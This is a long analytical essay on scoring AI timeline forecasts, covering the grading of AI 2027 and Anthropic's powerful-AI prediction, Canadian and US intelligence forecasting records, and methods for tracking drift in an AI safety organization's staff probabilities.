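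Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that he and his coauthors tried to make the AI 2027 story as plausible as they could at that level of detail. They didn't mean it as a list of events they each thought likely. For instance, they had to pick specific goals for the AI, and he thinks they gave that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. All of them thought 2027 was close to the most likely year for AI to automate human work, but Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved later by publication.

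The scenario's claims mostly lack probabilities, so they can't be given Brier scores. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured pace instead. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the ratio of actual to predicted pace, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February, using data to the end of 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The SWE-bench score had risen by 2.5 points, compared with the 13 they had predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

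The headline figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating, and got 58 to 66%. Taken individually, the predictions give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their reason for averaging by category is good, but their case would be stronger if they had chosen the method when they published the scenario.

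Second Thoughts objected that the most important prediction, how much AI speeds up its own development, had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo answered that the group had since lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025, where the scenario begins. He thought the speedup had grown about as fast as predicted, but from a lower starting point. A reader who wants to know whether AI research will soon be automated could reasonably give this prediction more weight than all the others, and it is also the hardest to measure.

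The estimate rose to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. Todd repeats the August range and calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the August grading left out the mid-2025 test scores, including the missed SWE-bench forecast, so some of the increase may come from the change in questions.

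In the August grading, the authors acknowledged clear misses. The scenario has the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together and making computing power a high priority by mid-2026, and they saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds. They wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but a survey is a weak test of a forecast if the forecasters start to doubt it only after its results contradict what they predicted.

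METR then reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research far more than the forecasters had expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was accelerating research about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure, though this did not regrade the whole scenario. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's models had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. That forecast earns a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. The people best known for a short-timelines scenario had erred toward long timelines, and they found out within three months because they had recorded their probabilities in August.

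The authors have done all the grading themselves. They publish their data and have reported results that embarrassed them, but they also chose the predictions, the measures and the averages, so an outsider with the same data might get a different figure. A pace of 65 or 90% also doesn't show that the rest of the scenario will happen, because someone who expected rapid progress until 2027 and a slowdown afterward would have predicted much the same results so far.

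### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which it described as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt set out to make this prediction specific enough to be proven wrong.

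Greenblatt first had to decide what the forecast meant. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that can do virtually all AI research and development, virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely in most fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the forecast as false. Anthropic hadn't given a probability, and its wording varied. One document used the words "we expect", while another used "could emerge". The first document cited an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such systems might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic's probability was about 50% and put his own at 6%.

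Waiting until July 2027 would leave little time to act on the answer, so he also compressed the timeline in *AI 2027* to make powerful AI arrive in March 2027. He then worked backward to list what should have happened by various dates in 2026.

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | A day's work for an engineer |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks' work |
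| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Virtually all |

For the end of 2026, Greenblatt himself expected a speedup of about 1.75x and tasks nearly a day long. He also said beforehand that if the June row came true, he would raise his probability that the forecast is right from 6% to about 15%. That change implies that the result is roughly 2.8 times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. However, Greenblatt reconstructed the checkpoints, and Anthropic never agreed to them.

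The forecast is still open in December 2026, and events have moved toward it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reports that he raised his probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the best outside evidence so far. After 11 weeks of work, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Greenblatt had thought that even making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. By that measure, METR's estimate is much closer to the aggressive timeline than to what he expected.

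The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. METR also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the result. The June checkpoint is also hard to judge, because Greenblatt didn't specify in the table whose estimate would count. Anthropic's staff reported in April that AI made their coding about four times as fast, which would meet the checkpoint, but Kokotajlo's own estimate in August was only twofold, which would not.

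Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress about twice as fast as before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. A doubling is still far short of full automation. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, which would make Anthropic's forecast either roughly right or a few months off.

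Anthropic's own decisions could affect the result too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, people who believed the forecast can blame the slowdown. The AI Futures Project now avoids this problem by forecasting what would happen if companies went as fast as they technically could, but those forecasts are harder to score if companies go slower. Whoever keeps a log should record in advance whether a deliberate pause cancels a question or counts as a "no".

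Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes a related ambiguity at OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shared a date of March 2028 for automated AI research. Pachocki called it an internal goal, said it might be quite wrong, and added that "this is currently how we plan and organize". Greenblatt couldn't tell how much of this was a forecast, and an employee might not be able to either. Recording a separate probability next to the date would remove the doubt.

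### Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, has kept a forecast log for years. Its staff attach probabilities to predictions about the grants they recommend, such as whether a grantee will reach a goal by a certain date. In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, Javier Prieto analyzed the 743 predictions that staff had scored by March 2022 and found them fairly well calibrated overall. Their Brier score was 0.217, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts were only modestly informative.

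The staff who made the predictions usually scored them too, which Prieto acknowledged could bias the scores. The subject matter is a more serious limitation for a planning scenario. Good calibration on grants is a reason to trust the staff's forecasts about grants, but a grantmaker can be very good at predicting whether a research group will hire three people by June and still have no idea when AI will automate research.

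### Late answers and easy questions

The questions that would decide between AI scenarios tend to resolve last. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of its eight main predictions, three are on track, one is clearly wrong, two are still open, and two are too early to grade. The scorecard lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader's standards to drift. Even so, a team could keep an excellent log by predicting every test score correctly until 2028 and still be wrong about whether high scores lead to automated research.

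Teams also tend to choose questions they can get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one claim they graded as correct, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it, and the AI Futures Project calls it "an easy one". A team that filled its log with such questions might give 98% to 50 events and see 49 happen. Its Brier score would be about 0.02, which looks excellent. But the outcome variance would also be about 0.02 and the discrimination would be zero, so the team would have learned nothing about its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

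Reporting all three parts of the score reveals this problem, but preventing it is better. Someone who favors the rival scenario can write half the questions, and the team can reject any question on which the two scenarios differ by less than, say, 20 points. That rule would exclude most questions about whether the next model will beat the last one but keep the question about METR's estimate, where the scenarios differ by 35 points.

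## What happened when intelligence agencies scored their forecasts

A small AI safety organization would need years to collect enough resolved questions to judge its forecasters, but a few intelligence agencies have already scored forecasts on a large scale. Their analysts did better than one might expect from the failure over Iraq, but the agencies seldom kept scoring them.

### Canada's 1,514 forecasts

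In the 2000s Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. He gave his analysts a fixed set of terms for uncertainty, each with a probability. "Very unlikely" meant 10%, for example, and "almost certain" meant 90%. The numbers appeared in internal drafts but not in the finished reports. Barnes was already tracking how events turned out when he met David Mandel, a behavioral scientist at Canada's defense research agency. Mandel recalls in Policy Options that he offered to do the statistical analysis.

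Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that the division's 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. One typical forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Barnes was studying analysts he had managed, but two experts from outside the division decided whether each event had happened. They agreed on 90% of 50 forecasts that both coded.

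The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, far better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Discrimination was 0.182 and the outcome variance was 0.240, so the forecasts accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes. The calibration error was 0.016. The best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock accounted for about 20% of the variance, though they were answering different questions.

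Mandel and Barnes also measured the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the analysts gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the analysts got 0.94. Senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones (0.951 versus 0.909).

Most of the calibration error came from underconfidence. Events that analysts called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The analysts were most cautious on hard questions and on questions important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical readers. Staff at an AI safety organization whose readers already share its planning scenario would feel less of that pressure.

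Because the analysts erred consistently in one direction, Mandel and Barnes could correct the forecasts afterward. They raised the odds of each forecast to the power of 2.2. A forecast of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, which become about 11 to 1, or 92%. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The division's scale had only nine values, so they also tried rounding each corrected forecast to the nearest value on the scale. This turned 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%, and the gap was 4.6 points.

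The researchers had chosen the power that best fit these same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones, and they advised other agencies not to copy it without studying their own record. An AI safety team should be even more careful, because the Canadian correction would turn a 20% credence in short timelines into about 5% for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Rounding the 20% up to 100% is worse, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can lower a credence of 100%.

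### The judgments nobody scored

The 94% figure covers only 39% of the judgments in the division's reports.

| Stage | Judgments remaining |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numeric probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| After removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

Mandel and Barnes checked whether some of these exclusions had made the analysts look better than they were. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts used words like "could" or "might", which were too vague to convert to a probability. Treating them all as 50% forecasts raised the Brier score to 0.097. In a separate check, giving partial scores to forecasts with unclear outcomes raised it to 0.090. Both are still good scores.

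The scoring excluded conditional forecasts, such as "if X happens, Y is likely", and explanations of past and current events. Together these made up 40% of the judgments, and planning assumptions often take one of these forms. The most damaging judgments in the 2002 Iraq estimate were about weapons that Iraq supposedly already had, so this kind of scoring would probably have excluded them.

Easy questions could also explain the good scores. Wars are rare, so an analyst can do well by repeatedly predicting that one won't start. Mandel and Barnes addressed this objection in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). They collected 3,622 forecasts expressed in words but could translate only 2,013 into numbers. Those forecasts were again accurate and underconfident, and the analysts did as well on key judgments, which a report presents as its most important, as on the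 rest. That makes it less likely that trivial forecasts inflated the score. But key judgments can be easy too, and the best test would be having someone else answer the same questions.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of work on scoring intelligence forecasts. The analysts were accurate whether or not they wrote down numbers themselves, but much of that accuracy was lost if readers interpreted the analysts' words for themselves. An organization could therefore have good forecasters and still mislead its own managers by writing "likely" in a strategy paper.

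### The American forecasting tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. It chose five teams from universities and industry to compete to give the most accurate probabilities for the same questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won easily. Its researchers wrote in Good Authority, a political science website, that they wanted to test whether training forecasters, bringing them together and combining their answers would make the forecasts more accurate.

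Tetlock's team recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some received about an hour of training in probability, including how to start from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Some worked alone and others in online teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that training improved accuracy by about 10% and that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone. Because assignment was random, the training and teamwork probably caused those gains.

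The project also took roughly the top 2% of its forecasters each year, called them superforecasters and put them in their own teams. They stayed ahead in later years, which was unlikely to be luck alone, although working with other excellent forecasters also helped. To combine everyone's answers, the researchers gave more weight to people with better records and then made the average more extreme, much as Mandel and Barnes did with the Canadian forecasts. Tetlock and Gardner say the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

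*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, calls the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% a misconception. The underlying study compared the intelligence community's forecasts with those produced by the superforecasters' project using its best method of combining forecasts. The project won partly because it combined its forecasts differently, so the 30% doesn't measure how much better one group of people was than the other.

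An AI safety organization can easily copy the hour of training, but the selection is harder to copy because a nonprofit with 30 employees can't keep only the top 2%. The tournament's questions had to resolve while it was running, so it couldn't test whether training or teamwork helps with a question that stays open for a decade.

### The classified prediction market

In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, launched an experimental prediction market for analysts. Participants used points to buy and sell shares in possible events. If a share pays 100 points when an event happens, a price of 30 points means the market's forecast is 30%. Thousands of people signed up, and several hundred took part regularly.

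Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared a prediction market with 41 highly regarded intelligence reports. They took 99 forecasts that the reports expressed in words, turned them into questions, and posted them on the market. They then asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability each forecast implied. The market's forecasts missed the outcomes by 0.302 on average, and the analysts' estimates missed by 0.416.

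Newer information doesn't seem to fully explain the market's advantage. The questions went up at least 13 days after each report came out, and usually more than a month after, but the advantage was largest when this delay was shortest. It also remained when the readers updated their estimates to reflect current events.

In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, Mandel (2019) objects to how the study measured the reports, because the five readers gave their own forecasts before estimating what the reports implied. He thinks it implausible that they could put their own views aside, and their forecasts and estimates had a correlation of 0.52. He also calculated Brier scores that Stastny and Lehner hadn't published.

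| Source of the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimates of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

Working alone, the readers were about as accurate as the market. Mandel concludes that the study may have measured how hard it is to extract a probability from a report, and he recommends giving the same questions to analysts and to the market. He is right that the comparison can't show how accurate the reports' writers were. The study is better evidence that the reports were vague. At least two readers gave estimates for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. The readers' own opinions probably explain some of the disagreement, but those opinions would have had less influence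 if the reports had included numbers.

The market also tended to overestimate how likely events were, a problem neither side of the dispute dwells on. The published counts imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened, while the market's average forecast was roughly 35% and the average estimate drawn from the reports was roughly 43%. Of the 15 events that the market put at around 70%, four happened. Someone who had known the overall rate and answered 18% every time would have scored about 0.15, probably better than the market.

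Stastny and Lehner suspect that the questions were unusually hard. Alternatively, people who read a warning about violence in a country may overestimate the chance of any specific violent event there. Either way, having several hundred participants didn't cancel out the error, because averaging removes only independent mistakes. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 500 forecasters still has about half the error variance of a single one. An AI safety organization that averages its staff's credences will have the same problem if the staff have all been planning around the same scenario.

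### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

Cosmic Bazaar is a forecasting website run by the British government office responsible for standards in intelligence analysis. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes how civil servants, diplomats, intelligence staff and academics enter forecasts anonymously and receive scores. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior official to disagree with a senior one. The site had about 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting program. INFER had agreed to run the same science and technology questions as Cosmic Bazaar so that the two could compare results.

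The British effort seems to have continued. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a company to supply and manage a crowd forecasting platform. As of January 2026, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which leads intelligence assessment in the British government, still listed crowd forecasting among its projects, though perhaps on a different platform.

INFER has closed. It grew out of Foretell, a Georgetown University project, and moved to the University of Maryland in 2022 with seed money from Open Philanthropy. It then became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND, 2024). By August 2026 that program had ended, and RAND had turned the site into a read-only archive. 3,433 people had made 200,901 forecasts there. The archive preserves 298 scored questions that researchers can still study, but policymakers can no longer submit new ones.

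### Why agencies seldom keep score

In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentage probabilities beside the judgments in some of its reports. Samuel Wilson, who became its director that May, wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the numbers. In July it extended them to every major judgment in one series of reports. The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years longer.

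*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history published by the CIA, suggests that the experiment ended largely because its sponsors left. Robert Ellsworth, the Pentagon official who had pushed hardest for it, departed in January 1977, and Wilson followed seven months later. Few readers complained. None of the 97 producers and readers of intelligence interviewed for a study that April mentioned the percentages as an example to follow. An analyst who had worked on the reports told Marchio that the agency also failed to track consistently whether its judgments came true. The agency therefore missed the main benefit of producing numbers.

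Many analysts prefer words to numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites Barnes's observation that his Canadian analysts found probabilities hard to calculate and worried that numbers would mislead readers. That worry is reasonable because readers may take "70%" to be more precise than the analyst intended. But the Canadian analysts kept their numbers out of the finished reports, so an agency can score its forecasts without printing the probabilities.

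Recording outcomes takes time and rarely helps anyone meet an immediate deadline. Some people may also fear what a scorecard would reveal. Mandel and Barnes mention this apprehension, although their results were favorable. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010) that many people in the intelligence community preferred to have experts review past analysis critically. They argue that in other fields such reviews have often taught experts the wrong lessons.

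Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that many officials think critics judge US intelligence unfairly by a handful of failures. The officials may be right, but without systematic scores they can't prove it when someone accuses their agencies of incompetence. In May 2026, more than a decade after the tournament ended, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, were still explaining to the agencies how forecasting could complement their existing methods.

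An AI safety organization will probably have the same difficulties on a smaller scale. If one enthusiastic researcher keeps the log, it may last only until that researcher changes jobs. The log is more likely to last if the board or a funder asks to see the scores every year, though a funder that chose the organization for its short-timelines work may be reluctant to ask.

### How a good average can hide a bad assumption

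An agency can keep a forecast log for years and still miss its most important error. In 2011, the last year of the Canadian study, uprisings brought down the governments of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, all in the region that Barnes's division covered. Mandel and Barnes don't report separately how the analysts did on those events.

The published averages would look excellent even if the analysts had been completely wrong about the most important development in their region. Suppose 15 of the 1,514 forecasts depended on the assumption that those governments were secure, and the analysts gave each a 90% chance of coming true and were wrong every time. Each of the 15 would have a Brier score of 0.81. Removing them would improve the division's overall score only from 0.074 to 0.067, and would raise the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% only from 94% to 95%.

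A planning scenario could cause the same kind of failure, because only a few of the questions in an AI safety team's log will depend directly on whether AI can take over research. To keep the other questions from hiding errors on those few, the team can label each question with the assumptions in its register that the forecast relies on, then score the forecasts for each assumption separately. In the illustration, this would make the average score of 0.81 on a group of 15 forecasts easy to notice.

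This works only for assumptions that someone has written down. If everyone on a team takes it for granted that today's leading companies will build the first AI able to do all AI research, nobody will think to label the questions that depend on that assumption, or to ask questions whose answers might show it is wrong.

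## Asking staff for their probabilities again at fixed intervals

A team can't use a forecast log to score its credence in the planning scenario itself until the scenario comes true or its deadline passes. But asking staff for their probabilities again every six or twelve months can show whether that credence is changing, and the team can then ask why.

### How to run a round

The question should keep the same wording in every round. The team that put short timelines at 20% in its register would ask staff how likely that assumption is, using the register's exact words. If the team has to change the wording, it should ask both versions in the same round to see how much the change affects the answers.

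The question should also say what to assume about events that could change the answer. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a report by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two employees who agree on the risk at each rate of progress could therefore give answers that differ fivefold because they assumed different rates.

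Even the format of the question affects people's forecasts. In their surveys, Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening by a particular year. Answers in the second format implied later dates, although the researchers could have expressed the same beliefs in either one.

As with the forecast log, staff answer privately first. They then see their previous answer and, if the new one differs, write down why. "METR's October estimate" is a reason that a colleague can check. "I've spent a lot of time with the forecasting team" is useful too, though people will only admit it if they know nobody will hold it against them. Discussion comes last, and anyone may revise an answer afterward, but the team should store revised answers separately because they are no longer independent.

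When a question has a fixed deadline, people can give the same answer again even though their beliefs have changed. Someone who gives 20% in December 2026 to an event by the end of 2029 is giving it three years to happen. If they think the chance is the same each year, it must be about 7% a year. After a year without the event, the same assumption implies only 14% for the remaining two years, so someone who answers 20% again has become more confident of fast progress. Most people expect the yearly chance to rise, so their answers should fall by less than this.

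A person's median date can move later without any change of mind. Someone who always thinks the event has a 7% chance of happening in the coming year will always have a median between nine and ten years away, so the date will move a year later every year.

The right interval depends partly on how the best forecasters revise their estimates. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. An employee who has given the same probability for two years may therefore be inattentive.

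Gradual drift would also look like a series of small revisions. The direction of the revisions can help identify it, since a person who expects to revise upward next time should do so now. A long run of small upward steps suggests either that the planning is influencing people or that they have been too slow to accept good evidence, and their written reasons may show which.

### Anonymity and old answers

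A junior employee may not want the director to know that they give the organization's planning scenario only a 5% chance. Anonymity helps, but if the survey is completely anonymous, nobody can tell whether the answers changed between surveys because people changed their minds or because different people responded. Someone outside management can give each person a code to use each time and keep the list of names private. In a small team, colleagues may still guess who wrote 5%, so the person who keeps the list should circulate only the median and the reasons.

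Staff should give a new probability before seeing their old one, because people who see their old answer first tend to stay close to it. But without the old figure, they may say 20% one day and 30% another without having learned anything. They should therefore see it after answering and have a chance to correct the new answer, and the team should keep both the new answer and any correction. If people often return to the old figure once they see it, much of the movement was probably noise.

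### Comparing staff with an outside panel

Suppose the staff median rises from 20% to 35% in a year. Some of that rise may be a response to news that people outside the organization have also seen. If an outside panel's median rose from 20% to 25% on the same question, news might explain five of the 15 points, leaving ten unexplained.

Converting the figures to odds shows how much evidence those ten points would require. The staff's odds rose about 2.2-fold (from 0.25 to 0.54), and the panel's rose 1.3-fold (from 0.25 to 0.33). To justify the difference, the staff would need further evidence that is about 1.6 times as likely if short timelines are right as if they are wrong. Odds also make the comparison fairer when the groups start at different probabilities. If the staff had started at 40%, the news that moved the panel from 20% to 25% would have moved the staff to about 47%.

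Before looking for this evidence, the team should check who answered in each round. Suppose its nine employees gave 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50% in the first round. The people who answered 5 and 15% then left, along with one of the two who answered 10%. In the second round, five of the remaining six raised their answers by five points, and the person at 50% gave the same answer. Three new employees answered 35, 40 and 60%.

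| Group | First median | Second median | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone employed at the time | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Six employees who answered both times | 27.5% | 32.5% | 5 points |
| Outside panel, same members both times | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The six who stayed changed their probabilities by the same amount as the panel, so turnover explains the whole gap. If the planning scenario determined whom the organization hired, this is still scenario capture, but asking the six to reconsider their reasoning wouldn't help. It would be better to change how the organization recruits and to keep asking the three who left for their probabilities, if they are willing.

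If the six had each moved by 15 points instead, the team would need to examine their reasons. It could show those reasons to some of the panelists and ask them the question again. If the panelists also moved to about 35%, the staff probably had good evidence or arguments that the panel had missed.

Either way, the ten-point gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that planning has changed anyone's beliefs. Staff may have seen unpublished results. METR's researchers, for example, based their estimate of Anthropic's progress partly on evidence that outsiders can't see, so they could reasonably have changed their estimates before an outside panel did. The gap could also be noise. If individual answers vary between rounds with a standard deviation of 15 points, the median change among nine people has a standard error of about six points, and noise in the panel's answers adds to that.

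The panel may also be wrong. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress, so a team that treated their median as the truth would have mistaken some good forecasts for drift. A team could also miss real drift, because panelists who read the same scenarios and go to the same conferences as the staff may drift with them, leaving no gap between the two groups' forecasts.

AI systems could provide a cheaper panel. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but by a margin so small that it could easily have been luck. An AI system has no job that depends on the planning scenario, and it can answer each round without seeing its previous answer. But Alexander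 says researchers still need to find out how well these systems handle conditional questions. Answers may also change because the system has been updated, so the team should give the old and new versions the same evidence before comparing their answers.

### The expert panel and the persuasion tournament

An organization can use an existing panel instead of recruiting its own. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey, due to run for three years, of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Staff can answer the survey's published questions and compare changes in their probabilities with changes in the panel's.

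In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. It asked again in spring 2026, the first time the survey had repeated a question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

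Individual answers changed more than these averages did, but most of the changes canceled out. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one point, and 11% moved down by more than one. If the changes followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 points. For a team of ten people whose changes varied that much, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is larger than the experts' whole shift. The institute could detect the experts' shift because 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

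The same survey included questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the combined probability would not reach 50% until about 2057. If an organization's staff held the same views as the panel but were asked for an unconditional median, their answer would be about seven years later than the panel's 2050 because of the wording alone.

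The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with wording too. In November 2025 it reported that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that "rapid" best described what had happened. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost certain that most panelists won't. Readers pointed this out in comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected its description.

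A panel's forecasts can also become outdated within weeks. In the spring survey, experts forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, so more than four-fifths of the increase that the experts expected by December had already happened.

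From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that tested whether people would agree after hearing each other's reasons. Experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of human extinction and other disasters, then tried to persuade each other. They exchanged millions of words, but their estimates barely converged. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%.

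*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a smaller study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, the skeptical group gave 0.12%, and neither moved much toward the other. Both groups also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

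These results weaken the test of showing the staff's reasons to an outside panel. The team learns something if the panelists change their probabilities, but the staff may have good evidence even if they don't, since people whose probabilities start far apart often stay far apart whatever they hear.

### The AI Futures Project's changing medians

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have kept an unusually full public record of their beliefs. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

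| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when they published | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo spent more than a year writing a story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and his median estimate for its arrival moved later. Scenario capture would be expected to move it earlier. He attributed the change mainly to a new argument from Lifland and a colleague, but said he probably found it convincing because of events such as the slowdown in gains from training larger models.

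Lifland's median moved seven years earlier over the same period, from 2038 to 2031. The first three years of that shift came in mid-2024. He later wrote that he had forgotten why, but thought part of the reason was that he had spent "a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He moved the other four years because an early version of the team's forecasting model gave shorter timelines than he had expected, and because AI systems did better than he had expected on a test of AI research engineering. When the team corrected errors in the model, he moved his median later again, and by January 2026 it was back at 2035.

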